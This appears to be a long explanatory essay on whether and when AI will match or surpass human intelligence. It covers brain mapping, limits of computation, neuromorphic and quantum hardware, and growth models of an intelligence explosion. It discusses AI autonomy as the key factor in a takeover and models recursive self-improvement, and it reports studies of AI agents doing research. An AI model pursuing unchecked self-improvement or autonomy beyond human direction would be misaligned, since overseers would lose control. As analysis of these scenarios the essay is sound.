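In one of his replies, Kurzweil took Allen to be claiming that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. He called this impossible because the design would then require hundreds of trillions of bytes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would fill about 460 trillion bytes. The human genome has three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 million bytes, and Kurzweil reckoned that it contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information. A genome that small cannot list every connection, so it must hold rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly. Kurzweil estimated that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognising units.

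This establishes that the inherited part of the design is compact, but not that it is easy to discover. The biologist PZ Myers had attacked an earlier version of the argument in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He argued that measuring the information that starts a process puts no upper limit on the complexity of the process if later interactions keep adding information. He wrote that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel chip to show how little information it takes to create every operating system and computer game.

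The analogy is loose, since programmers supply a chip's software from outside, whereas much of an embryo's structure follows from its genes and the chemistry around them. But Myers was right on the point that matters for the forecast. A genome is a recipe that only a living cell can read, so scientists can't get from the genome to the brain without knowing what cells do with it. A short recipe can also have results that nobody can predict without carrying it out.

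Kurzweil acknowledged that experience adds a great deal of information to the brain's inherited design. He added that "the same can be said of AI systems", which has proved the most far-sighted remark in his reply.

Cannon (2011) joined the debate that month with *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without knowing what its parts were for. Cannon's proposal would need no theory of thought, but it would still need a good theory of the neuron, and Allen and Greaves doubted that science would have one in time.

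### A canvas without a picture

By 2016, governments at least had the necessary hardware. Lenzen (2016), in *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?* ("Computers, cleverer than people?"), an article for the German magazine *Psychologie Heute*, reports a comparison by Helge Ritter, a professor of neuroinformatics at Bielefeld. The fastest computer of the time, in China, performed 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 1.5 million for each of the brain's 20 billion neurons. Ritter thought this made the computer competitive with the brain, even though each nerve impulse goes to thousands of other neurons, and that it ought to be possible to reproduce everything that happens in a human brain. But he said "We have the canvas, but not yet the picture," meaning that detailed knowledge of what to run was still missing.

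Twenty billion neurons is a low count. The usual figure for the whole brain is now about 86 billion, most of them in the cerebellum. That reduces each neuron's share to about 350,000 operations per second, but Ritter's point still holds. The Chinese machine also had three times the capacity that Kurzweil had assigned to a brain in 2005, yet nobody could make it think. Either Kurzweil's estimate was too low or software was the obstacle, and Ritter clearly believed it was software.

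Ritter firmly expected machines to become more intelligent than people in the long run, and Mainzer told Lenzen that everyone who knows the technology comes to that conclusion. But Ritter also said that if his team left the laboratory and accidentally shut a fly inside, the fly, with its cubic millimetre of brain, would be the most complex creature there.

### The fly and the mouse

Eight years later scientists had a wiring diagram of that fly's brain. They make such maps, called connectomes, by cutting tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing each nerve fibre from slice to slice.

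| Year | What researchers mapped | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Nervous system of a roundworm | 302 | about 7,000 |
| 2023 | Brain of a fruit fly larva | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| 2024 | Brain of an adult fruit fly | 139,255 | over 50 million |
| 2025 | One cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex | about 84,000 | 523 million |
| For comparison | A whole human brain | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion |

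The largest complete brain map grew about 460-fold in the 38 years between the roundworm's map and the adult fly's, doubling roughly every four years. A human brain map would take another nineteen doublings. Even if maps doubled in size every year from 2024, as Kurzweil said brain data did, the human map would arrive in about 2043, well after 2029. At the historical rate, it would not arrive until the next century. But two maps are weak evidence of a trend, and the step from the larval fly's map to the adult's took only a year.

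Brain maps have not quickly led to working models either. Biologists have had the wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons for four decades and still cannot simulate everything the worm does. A wiring diagram leaves out how strong most connections are and which chemical signals travel outside them. In a 2023 study, Princeton researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the researchers expected from the wiring.

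Researchers have had more success with the fly. In 2024 a team that included researchers at Berkeley simulated nearly its whole brain, treating every neuron as the same simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube fired too. The team tested some of the model's predictions on living flies, and most were correct. The model left out hormones and learning, so its success with feeding gives some support, at least for simple reflexes, to Kurzweil's belief that researchers can ignore much of the biological detail.

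Larger simulations are based on less knowledge of the wiring. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, and Japanese colleagues announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They assembled the wiring from databases of cell types and typical connections, since nobody had traced a whole mouse cortex. A 2024 simulation by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai had 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. The group estimated the connections from MRI scans, which are far too coarse to show single nerve fibres. The simulation reproduced patterns of blood oxygen in a resting brain and could respond to a visual task, but it did not think like a person.

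Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the European Union's Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years. The project ran from 2013 to 2023, cost about €600 million and ended without one. Allen and Greaves have been much closer to the truth than Kurzweil about the pace of brain science. This does not prove that their "complexity brake" exists, because some of the delay comes from the manual labour involved. Correcting the computer's tracing errors in the map of an adult fly's brain took about 33 person-years.

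That tracing also reverses the order Kurzweil expected, since AI came first and is now helping brain science. Artificial neural networks followed most of the fibres through the images, and without them the fly and mouse maps would have taken far too long to make.

### Networks trained on data

The AI we have today came by the third route, building from scratch. Lenzen describes how researchers in the 1980s and 1990s spent many hours turning human knowledge into rules for computers, with little success, and then switched to machines that learn. Google gave one such system ten million still images from YouTube, and it formed a category for cats without anyone telling it what a cat was.

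Today's leading systems started in much the same way, as networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers set at random. To train a language model, engineers have it predict the next word in a text, measure the error and adjust every number slightly to reduce it, repeating this across trillions of words. The network learns most of what it does through this process, and its makers understand the result only in part. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the error fell smoothly as the computation used in training rose, by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase. A company could therefore get better software by buying more hardware, without a new theory of cognition.

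Allen and Greaves's argument depended on scientific understanding coming before capable software. They did not foresee today's AI systems, which hold conversations, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems without that understanding. Mainzer saw the change early. He told Lenzen that he had once hoped to describe the brain in equations and solve them to predict people's behaviour, but that "we no longer need these equations", because algorithms could find the patterns in large amounts of data.

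Kurzweil was partly right about brain science. Artificial neurons are loosely modeled on real ones, and the layered networks that first recognized images well were partly inspired by experiments on the visual cortex of cats. In 2011 he said he aimed to find "biologically inspired methods" to speed up AI, and he conceded that much of the field had advanced without knowing how the brain does similar things. His point about the genome also looks stronger than it did, because the code that defines and trains a large network is short, and nearly all the information in the finished system comes from learning. But engineers found that code by experimenting on computers. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, grew out of work on machine translation.

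The new route is much less efficient than the brain. Ritter observed that a three-year-old has lived for little more than a million minutes and so can have taken at most a few million learning steps, while learning algorithms often needed billions. The gap has since widened. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), many thousands of times more language than any child hears. Developers have compensated for not knowing how brains learn by using far more data and computation.

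Kurzweil could therefore be wrong about how the software will be developed and still be right about the date. The slow progress of brain mapping greatly weakens his reasons for expecting the software by 2029, but it is hardly any evidence against the date itself, because AI development no longer depends on mapping the brain. The success of trained networks does not refute Allen and Greaves's conclusion either, because that conclusion was about 2045.

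The change of route does undermine the use of one brain's computing power as the threshold. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ cps is an estimate of what it takes to run a brain, but the new systems need most of their computation for training, before anyone uses them. A brain working at that rate would perform about 10²⁵ computations in its first thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many to train GPT-4, its 2023 model, which was still well short of human-level AI.

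## Mainzer's case from the theory of computation

Mainzer thinks digital computers have limits that no amount of data or speed can remove, and the success of trained networks did not settle whether he is right. He hopes new kinds of hardware will go beyond those limits.

### Intelligence without a human yardstick

Mainzer rejects humans as the standard for intelligence, partly because nobody has defined intelligent human thought. He cites Einstein's remark that time is what a clock measures, and wants to define intelligence by measurable quantities too, namely autonomy, complexity and efficiency.

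Autonomy, complexity and efficiency are fairly easy to measure in some fields. Carmakers grade a vehicle's autonomy from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive anywhere by itself. Computer scientists measure a problem's complexity by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the problem gets bigger. They measure a method's efficiency by the time, memory or energy it uses.

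Mainzer's three measures do not produce a single ranking of intelligence, because he gives no rule for weighing autonomy against complexity. A chess program solves a harder problem than any toddler faces, but someone has to start it, while the toddler decides what to try next. His definition does not settle which of them is more intelligent overall. A machine clearly surpasses a person only at a particular problem, when it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Machines therefore surpass people at different times for different abilities, such as in the 1940s for arithmetic.

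The definition works less well for problems that nobody has stated precisely. Mathematicians can study the complexity of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers, but not that of comforting a friend or choosing a research topic. Many people who doubt that machines will catch up have abilities like these in mind.

Of the three measures, autonomy matters most for a takeover, because a very capable machine that acts only on request leaves people in charge. The neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg doubts that current AI can acquire real autonomy, by which he means the ability to set one's own goals. In hpd's interview *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026) ("Present-day AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"), he argues that machines cannot develop it without roots in a real and social environment. Mainzer's standard is lower, because a car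 that finds its own way has a good deal of autonomy in his sense even if its passenger chose the destination.

### What no program can decide

The machine that Turing described in 1936 has an endless tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol such as 0 or 1. A head reads one square at a time. A finite table of instructions determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which instruction comes next. Mainzer (2025) explains in *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI") that, according to Church's thesis, a Turing machine can simulate any digital algorithm. Turing also showed that one universal machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. Phones and supercomputers are universal machines, apart from their limited memory. With enough memory, a slower computer can eventually reach any answer that a faster one can.

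Some questions lie beyond all of them. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program settles the matter only if it stops. No program can answer the question correctly in every case, and Mainzer's one-sentence reason is that such a program would contradict the existence of a real number that no machine can compute. Written out, the proof goes like this:

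1. Suppose that a program H could always tell whether a program halts.
2. List all possible programs, the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order.
3. For each number n, use H to find out whether the nth program ever prints an nth digit. If it does, run it until then and write down a different digit. If it does not, write down a 5.
4. The resulting string of digits differs in at least one place from the output of every program on the list.
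5. But steps 2 and 3 are themselves a program that prints digits, so that program is on the list too. Its output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem. If a reliable set of axioms yielded a proof of every mathematical truth, a computer could determine whether any given program will stop by working through all possible proofs until it found a proof that the program stops or a proof that it doesn't.

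These limits would put machines at a disadvantage only if people escaped them, and Mainzer does not claim that people do. Mainzer and Kahle (2022), in *Grenzen der KI*, a book with the same title as the later essay, wrote that undecidable problems limit natural and artificial intelligence alike. (Reinhard Kahle is a philosopher of science at Tübingen.)

People's own attempts at the halting problem support this. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateurs finished deciding which Turing machines with five states and two symbols halt when they start on a blank tape. The longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, and the group needed a computer-checked proof to be sure that no halting machine of this size runs longer. For larger machines, the question can be impossible for anyone to decide. Programmers have designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that searches for a contradiction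 in the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs for ever, but Gödel's work implies that nobody can prove this from the axioms themselves.

The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human mathematicians can do things no Turing machine can. He supposes that a consistent system of axioms and rules, F, captures everything a mathematician could ever prove. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that F cannot prove, but that is true if F is consistent. Penrose argues that the mathematician can see that G is true, so F does not capture everything the mathematician can prove.

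The weak step is the claim that mathematicians can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and a computer can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent, and it is hard to see how they could check this for a system as large as a description of their own reasoning. They also make mistakes, so an accurate description of their reasoning might well be inconsistent. Penrose suspects that the extra power comes from undiscovered quantum physics in microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states there would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too short a time to affect the firing of a nerve cell, though Penrose's supporters dispute Tegmark's figures. If Penrose is right, ordinary computers will never match mathematicians, but engineers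 might build devices that use the same physics.

Landgrebe and Smith claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that runs on a computer. Mainzer has also spent much of his career on complex systems but does not draw this conclusion. He points out that engineers mastered flight once they understood aerodynamics, and then built jet aircraft unlike anything that evolved. An exact model of the brain may be unnecessary as well as impossible.

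Undecidability limits what people can guarantee about machines. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Engineers do not need such a procedure if they restrict themselves to designs they can verify. In his book, Mainzer calls for testing and formal proof of AI programs. He adds in the 2025 essay that tests reveal only the errors testers happen to find, and that nobody can yet follow the workings of large neural networks in detail.

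### Statistics without causes

Mainzer also objects to how most current AI learns. A learning algorithm receives pairs of inputs and outputs and estimates properties of the probability distribution behind them. He argues that this cannot reveal causes, however large the data, and compares the dispute to that between Hume and Kant. In his account, Hume thought that people merely associate events that regularly occur together, such as lightning and thunder, while Kant thought that they form hypotheses about causes and test them by experiment.

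A barometer illustrates how data can leave out causes. Suppose that storms come on half of all days, and that the barometer reads low on 90 per cent of stormy days and 10 per cent of calm ones. A storm then accompanies a low reading 90 per cent of the time. The figures would be the same if low readings caused the storms. The two accounts differ only in what would happen if someone pushed the needle down by hand. A storm would follow 90 per cent of the time if the needle causes storms, and 50 per cent of the time if it does not. A series of such pushes can therefore show which account is correct, which no number of further observations can do.

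This is a limit on passive observation, and people are subject to it too, which is why they do experiments. Machines can also experiment. A program that learns chess by playing finds out what its own moves lead to, and chatbots produce answers and receive feedback during a stage of training called reinforcement learning. Human writing also reports the results of many experiments, so a network trained on text can learn about many causes secondhand, as most people do. Mainzer treats the problem as one that engineers can work on. He recommends combining machine learning with causal learning, which infers causes from interventions and assumptions about natural laws, and with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof.

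He is much harsher about ChatGPT. In the 2025 essay, he calls it a "stochastic machine" and says it cannot do even the simplest mathematics. It might reproduce the definition of a prime number from its training texts, he writes, but it could not use it to decide whether a given number is prime. He also denies that it can write computer programs. In his view, it only imitates and recombines stored fragments by guessing, though so well that educated people cannot tell the difference.

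That complaint was fair about the first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, which often got long multiplications wrong. But it is wrong as a claim about what such systems can ever do, and the theory of computation helps to explain why. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word or piece of a word, so it cannot complete a long calculation in a single step. It can, however, write down intermediate results and read them again, using its own text much as a Turing machine uses its tape.

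In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied an idealised version of these networks in which the number of intermediate steps may grow as a power of the problem's size. They proved that such networks can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that also grows no faster than some power of the size. Three Indian computer scientists had proved in 2002 that testing whether a number is prime is one of these problems.

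The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. What AI systems have achieved is better evidence on that point. By October 2026, when hpd reported on a symposium about AI in Nuremberg, an AI had solved hundreds of the most demanding mathematical problems, so a system that learned by predicting text can evidently do more than guess.

Mainzer and Kahle had been more careful in 2022. They doubted that AI could ever find solutions as mathematicians do, because mathematicians draw on so much background knowledge, but they did not rule it out. Their preface recalled the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Dreyfus was right about programs that follow rules written by experts, but trained neural networks later overcame many of the limits he had described. Mainzer and Kahle concluded that people should be cautious about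 declaring absolute limits, since these may apply only to certain systems at a certain stage of development. Much as with Dreyfus's book, later systems have overcome limits that Mainzer described in his remark about ChatGPT.

### Integer, rational and real weights

Mainzer bases his theoretical case for new hardware on a ranking of neural networks by the kind of numbers they use as weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the result for whole-number weights in 1956, and the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved the results for the other kinds in the 1990s.

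| Weights | Equivalent machine | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Finite automaton, which has a fixed amount of memory | Tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s |
| Rational numbers (fractions) | Turing machine | Check that brackets match, however deeply they are nested |
| Real numbers | Turing machine with access to answers it could not compute | Tell whether the nth program halts, given the right weight |

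Fractions help because they can have any number of digits, so a single neuron's activity can hold an entire memory. To store a bit, the network divides the neuron's value by four and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. To read the latest bit, it checks whether the value is below or above one half. Two such neurons can hold the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of the head.

Real numbers also include some whose digits no program can produce. One of them has a 1 as its nth binary digit if the nth program halts, and a 0 if it does not. A network with this number as a weight could use its digits to solve the halting problem. Mainzer compares such networks to Turing's "oracle machines", which can consult an outside source for answers they cannot compute. He sees a parallel in researchers who rely on findings from neighbouring fields that they could not establish themselves. But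 any real collection of such findings is finite, so a Turing machine could store all of it on its tape and still be unable to solve the halting problem.

The difficulty is getting the uncomputable number into the network. A programmer cannot calculate it, and training on a digital computer cannot find it, because training is itself a program. The logician Martin Davis objected that Siegelmann's networks produce uncomputable results only because someone has given them uncomputable numbers.

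Even if nature provided such a number, say as the strength of an electrical connection, a device would have to measure it to the nth digit. The best optical clocks, which are among the most precise instruments ever built, are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, or sixty binary digits. A connection strength measured that precisely would settle the halting problem for the first sixty programs. In 2023, engineers announced a record of 2,048 distinguishable levels, or eleven binary digits, for memristors, the components that Mainzer hopes will make analogue computing practical.

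Noise weakens such networks even more. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that an arbitrarily small amount of analogue noise reduces them from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the level of finite automata. Digital computers largely avoid this problem by restoring every signal to a clean 0 or 1 as they go, so that small errors do not build up. Nerve cells are noisy too, so even if the brain computes with continuous quantities, this is unlikely to let it compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

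Mainzer supports his contrast between digital and analogue machines with two theorems. Gödel showed in 1931 that some questions about whole numbers are undecidable, while Alfred Tarski showed in 1951 that a mechanical procedure can answer every question about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. For example, x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution exactly when b² is at least 4c. But Tarski's procedure runs on an ordinary digital computer, so it is no argument for analogue hardware. The questions it answers are decidable because those operations are not enough to distinguish whole numbers from other real numbers, and describing the step-by-step running of a program requires whole numbers.

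Mainzer's most practical example is medical imaging, in which a computer works back from a scanner's measurements to a picture of the organ. He says that digital machines cannot solve some of these "inverse problems", but that machines that handle real numbers exactly can. Mathematicians in Munich have proved results of this kind, and a small example shows why the difficulty arises. The task is to find the x and y that satisfy x + ay = 1 and make |x| + |y| as small as possible. If a is slightly less than 1, the best answer is x = 1 and y = 0. If a is slightly more than 1, the best answer jumps to x = 0 and y = 1/a. A computer that receives a as a series of increasingly accurate approximations may never be able to determine which side of 1 it lies on.

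An analogue device would have to measure a, and noise would leave the value just as uncertain. Hospitals still produce scans with digital computers every day, because doctors need a good picture of the particular patient, not a method guaranteed to work on every possible input.

### Quantum and neuromorphic computers

As a remedy, Mainzer proposes "hybrid AI", which would combine digital, analogue and quantum computing in hardware modelled on the brain. He wants it to remain a service to people.

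A quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem either, because an ordinary computer can simulate it. The simulation needs up to 2ⁿ numbers to describe the state of n quantum bits, and each extra quantum bit doubles the work. Mainzer (2024), in *Superintelligenz durch Quantencomputer?* ("Superintelligence through quantum computers?"), accepts that quantum computers do not change the limits of computability, but he expects them to overcome practical limits by increasing computing capacity exponentially.

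In the 2025 essay, he adds that quantum computers can provably solve some problems in polynomial time that classical machines cannot. This goes too far, because computer scientists have proved such gaps only in artificial settings where the machine queries a black box. The best-known practical example is Peter Shor's 1994 quantum method for factoring large numbers into primes, which takes polynomial time. The published classical methods take far longer, but no one has proved that a fast one is impossible.

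There is also no proof that quantum computers can quickly solve NP-complete problems, which arise throughout planning, scheduling and logic. One example is assigning true or false to each variable in a long logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but finding one seems to be hard. A fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. In 1996 Lov Grover discovered how a quantum computer can search N possibilities in roughly √N steps, and other researchers proved that no quantum method that only tests candidates can do much better.

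For a formula with 100 variables, Grover's method on a quantum computer reduces 2¹⁰⁰ trials to about 2⁵⁰. At a billion trials a second, this cuts the time from 40 trillion years to 13 days. With 200 variables, the quantum computer would also need 40 trillion years. A method that exploited the structure of the formula might be much faster, and nobody has ruled that out for quantum or ordinary computers. People have no fast general method for these problems, so a machine could surpass people without one.

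Energy use is the more convincing argument for brain-like hardware. Lenzen contrasts the brain's 20 watts with supercomputers that use as much electricity as a small town. Mainzer makes the same comparison for Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz, in his chapter on superintelligence, according to Staskiv's Ukrainian review of the book, *Еволюція штучного інтелекту на тлі прогресу комп’ютерних наук та інженерії* (2021). Tianhe-2, the Chinese supercomputer whose speed Ritter compared with the brain's, drew about 18 megawatts, as much as 900,000 brains.

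Digital computers use much of their energy moving data between the memory and the processor. A neuromorphic computer saves energy by keeping the two in the same place. It can do this with a grid of memristors, whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. Each memristor stores one weight. When a voltage arrives, the current equals the voltage times the memristor's conductance, and currents that meet in the same wire add up. The grid therefore calculates a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network, without fetching any weights from a separate memory. Eleven binary digits of precision are more than enough for this, though they don't help solve the halting problem.

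Hanel (2016) reports in *Artificial intelligence and neurorobotics* that Mainzer thought the leap to superintelligence might come with a neuromorphic computer that combined technical efficiency with the advantages of evolution. Neither Hanel nor Lenzen mentions a year for it.

Neuromorphic hardware still uses far more power than the brain. Hala Point, a neuromorphic system that Intel announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts. At the same rate, a system with the brain's 86 billion neurons would use about 194,000 watts, nearly 10,000 times as much as a brain. Conventional chips have also improved, and AI developers still use them to train their leading models. The most efficient supercomputer of 2024 performed about 73 billion calculations for each joule of energy, compared with about 2 billion for Tianhe-2. Neuromorphic hardware is therefore more likely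 to affect when machines might surpass human intelligence by making computation cheaper than by making new kinds of thought possible. If it succeeds, it could be one of the successors to today's chips that are required for Kurzweil's price trend to continue.

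## Models and tests of AI that improves AI

Cheaper computation and better hardware might bring human-level AI sooner, but they do not explain why machines would go on to reach superintelligence. Good's intelligence explosion would explain that, but whether it would take weeks or centuries depends largely on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

### A growth equation and its exponent

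A simple equation isolates the disagreement:

dI/dt = cI^r

I is the intelligence of the best AI, c sets the overall pace, and r describes how strongly intelligence affects the rate of its own improvement. Doubling I multiplies that rate by 2^r. If r = 1, the AI improves twice as fast but has twice as far to go to its next doubling, so all doublings take equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is above 1, each takes less time. With c = 1 and a starting value of 1, three values of r give these results:

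| r | Solution | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | I at t = 1 | I at t = 1.9 | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 0.59 | 0.41 | 4 | 400 | infinite from t = 2 |

In the last case each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into two units of time. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, because chips, electricity or undiscovered algorithms would run short first, but the curve could still pass 400 before then. The three cases would be hard to tell apart early on with noisy measurements, since at t = 1 the slowest has reached 2.25 and the fastest only 4.

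Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the value of r depends on the scale used to measure it. For example, the exponential growth of the r = 1 curve becomes steady, straight-line growth on a logarithmic scale. The r = 1.5 curve, however, goes to infinity at t = 2 on either scale.

In IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Goertzel and Richard Loosemore asked how large and how fast growth must be to count as an explosion. They set the minimum at general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) calculates that a thousandfold rise would take twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years, and notes that most defenders therefore assume faster than exponential growth. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite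 at 18 months.

### Felten's savings account and Chalmers's generations

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, denied that exponential growth amounts to an explosion. In a January 2018 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that a savings account paying 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially, but doesn't make its owner unimaginably rich. Computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, he wrote, yet life had changed only gradually. He argued that people do not value computation for its own sake, and that each doubling does less than the last for the things they do value, such as health.

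Felten's main evidence came from chess. Elo ratings are defined so that a player 100 points ahead wins 64 per cent of the time. For more than thirty years the ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence grows with time T roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. In the growth equation, r then falls towards zero.

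Whether progress in chess looks linear depends on the scale, though. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so Felten's straight line is also an exponential rise in the odds. Neither version shows how much a better machine would speed up the design of the next one, because chess programs do not design chess programs. Steady progress was also enough for them to surpass the world champion. Felten had set aside growth faster than exponential because a growth rate cannot become infinite, but a curve with r = 1.5 could rise a long way before it hit a limit. He granted that nobody can know whether machine design resembles chess, and left the burden of proof with those who predict an explosion.

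The philosopher David Chalmers had tried to meet that burden in 2010. He argued that once people build human-level AI, they or the AI will soon extend the same methods to build something more intelligent, and that each such system can design a better one in turn. His argument relies on what he called a proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this was, if anything, cautious, because Turing was perhaps not so far above the average person in raw ability, yet he helped to create the computer, while the average person designs nothing of the kind.

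Suppose each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor. A thousandfold rise then takes 73 generations, or 73 years at one generation a year. If the first generation takes a year to design and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, all 73 fit into ten years. Chalmers's thesis concerns the size of the steps, so it can be true without a sudden explosion. A single comparison between Turing and other people is weak evidence for a claim about 73 steps, all but the first few of which lie beyond human experience.

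### Diminishing returns

The AI researcher Toby Walsh answered Chalmers with a counterexample in 2016. If the first improvement adds half of the machine's original intelligence, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the machine can improve itself forever without ever doubling its original intelligence. No value of r gives such a ceiling, since even at r = 0.5 intelligence eventually passes any level. Walsh's example is similar to the S-curves that critics raised against Kurzweil, and in both cases the mathematics does not determine where the ceiling is. Walsh also distinguished skill at a task from skill at improving oneself, since learning to play Go better does not make a program better at learning.

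Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies added more people and money. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because easy discoveries would be just as scarce for machines.

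The semiconductor figures are less discouraging than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. An eighteen-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of the transistor count. The effort grew slowly because people and capital are slow to multiply, but AI systems doing research would multiply as their work succeeded.

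The same reasoning gives a value for r. Let s be the number of times AI doubles in ability when the total research effort to date doubles, so that I grows as E^s, where E is that total. If AIs do all the research, E grows at a rate proportional to I, and a little calculus gives

r = 2 − 1/s

Growth speeds up when s is greater than 1. Returns can diminish in Thorstad's sense, with each discovery taking more effort than the last, even when s = 5, which makes r = 1.8. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only when doubling the effort less than doubles ability. The chip industry is an imperfect guide to AI, because much of its effort went into factories and equipment, which take time to build however clever people are.

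Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has tried to estimate s for AI software. Its models describe a "software-only" explosion, in which AIs improve algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. In August 2025 Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for s from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. In the growth equation, that range gives an r from −0.5 to 1.7. The midpoint gives an r of 1.17, at which each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden also assumed that software would eventually approach a limit. They gave a software explosion about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. So even people who take the idea very seriously thought a curve like Bostrom's unlikely, and their range for s includes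 values that produce no explosion.

### Bottlenecks

A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad illustrates this with a calculation from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as it was, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Experiments, which need scarce chips, may well be the slow part of AI research. A 2012 thought experiment by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter helps to show why. He asked what a society of simulated minds would notice if the computers running it became much faster. If everything in the simulation sped up together, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down, while outsiders would see activity too fast to follow. Hutter concluded that more speed is not the same as more intelligence.

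Suppose the inhabitants are AI researchers running at a thousand times human speed. They live through a year in under nine hours, but a month-long training run on outside hardware seems to them to last 83 years. They would have plenty of time to plan it. The central disagreement about a software-only explosion is probably whether good planning can make up for so few experiments.

The data do not settle whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two versions of an economic model to data from four leading AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Extra researchers could make up for the shortage in one version, but not in the other, which took account of the growing size of the experiments that matter. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, concluded that the whole debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize",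 and called for experiments.

### What AI agents can do in research

The growth equation assumes the machines do the research. If people still have to supply something essential, the feedback is incomplete, whatever the value of r. In 2026 several groups measured how close AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had come to doing all of the research.

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its own research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. An AI classifier estimated how long each task the researchers delegated would have taken a person and judged whether the agent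 had succeeded. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

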